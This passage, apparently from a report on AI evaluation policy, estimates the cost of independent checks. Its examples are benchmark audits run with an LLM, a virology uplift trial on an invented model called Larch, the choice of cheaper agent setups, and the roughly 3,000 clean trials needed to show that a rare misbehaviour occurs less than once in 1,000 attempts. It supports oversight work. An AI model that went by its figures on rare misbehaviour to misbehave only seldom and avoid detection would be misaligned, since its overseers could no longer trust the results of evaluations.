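Many useful checks need very little computing power. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that using Claude Opus 4.7 to look for flaws in a 500-task benchmark costs about $200 to $400. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found serious faults by reading documents. A fetal ultrasound study in the PAAI sample ran on a single consumer graphics chip in Barcelona. The African hospitals that supplied scans were held back by a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, not of hardware.

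The same is true of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's price as $30 per million output tokens. At that price, 200 virology answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $12. Repeating the novice trial would cost more, mainly to pay participants. Forty volunteers paid $25 an hour for two eight-hour days would cost $16,000. An evaluator would need the company's test logs to check its original results, and computing power can't replace those logs.

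Evaluators can also lower their costs by choosing models and agent software well. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one combination scored 40% and cost $1,577, while another scored 42% and cost $171. Evaluators could save more by publishing full records of their runs, so that other teams don't have to pay to repeat the same tests. Goyal and colleagues found that, for some audits, better access helped much more than a larger probe.

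Computing power matters most when someone claims that a model almost never misbehaves. An evaluator needs to run about 3,000 attempts without seeing a behaviour to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000. That would cost about $3,900 for short web tasks at $1.30 each, or about $504,000 for long hacking tasks at $168 each. A skilled tester might disprove the claim for much less by finding a situation that brings out the behaviour sooner, but if the claim is true, the evaluator has to pay for all 3,000 attempts.
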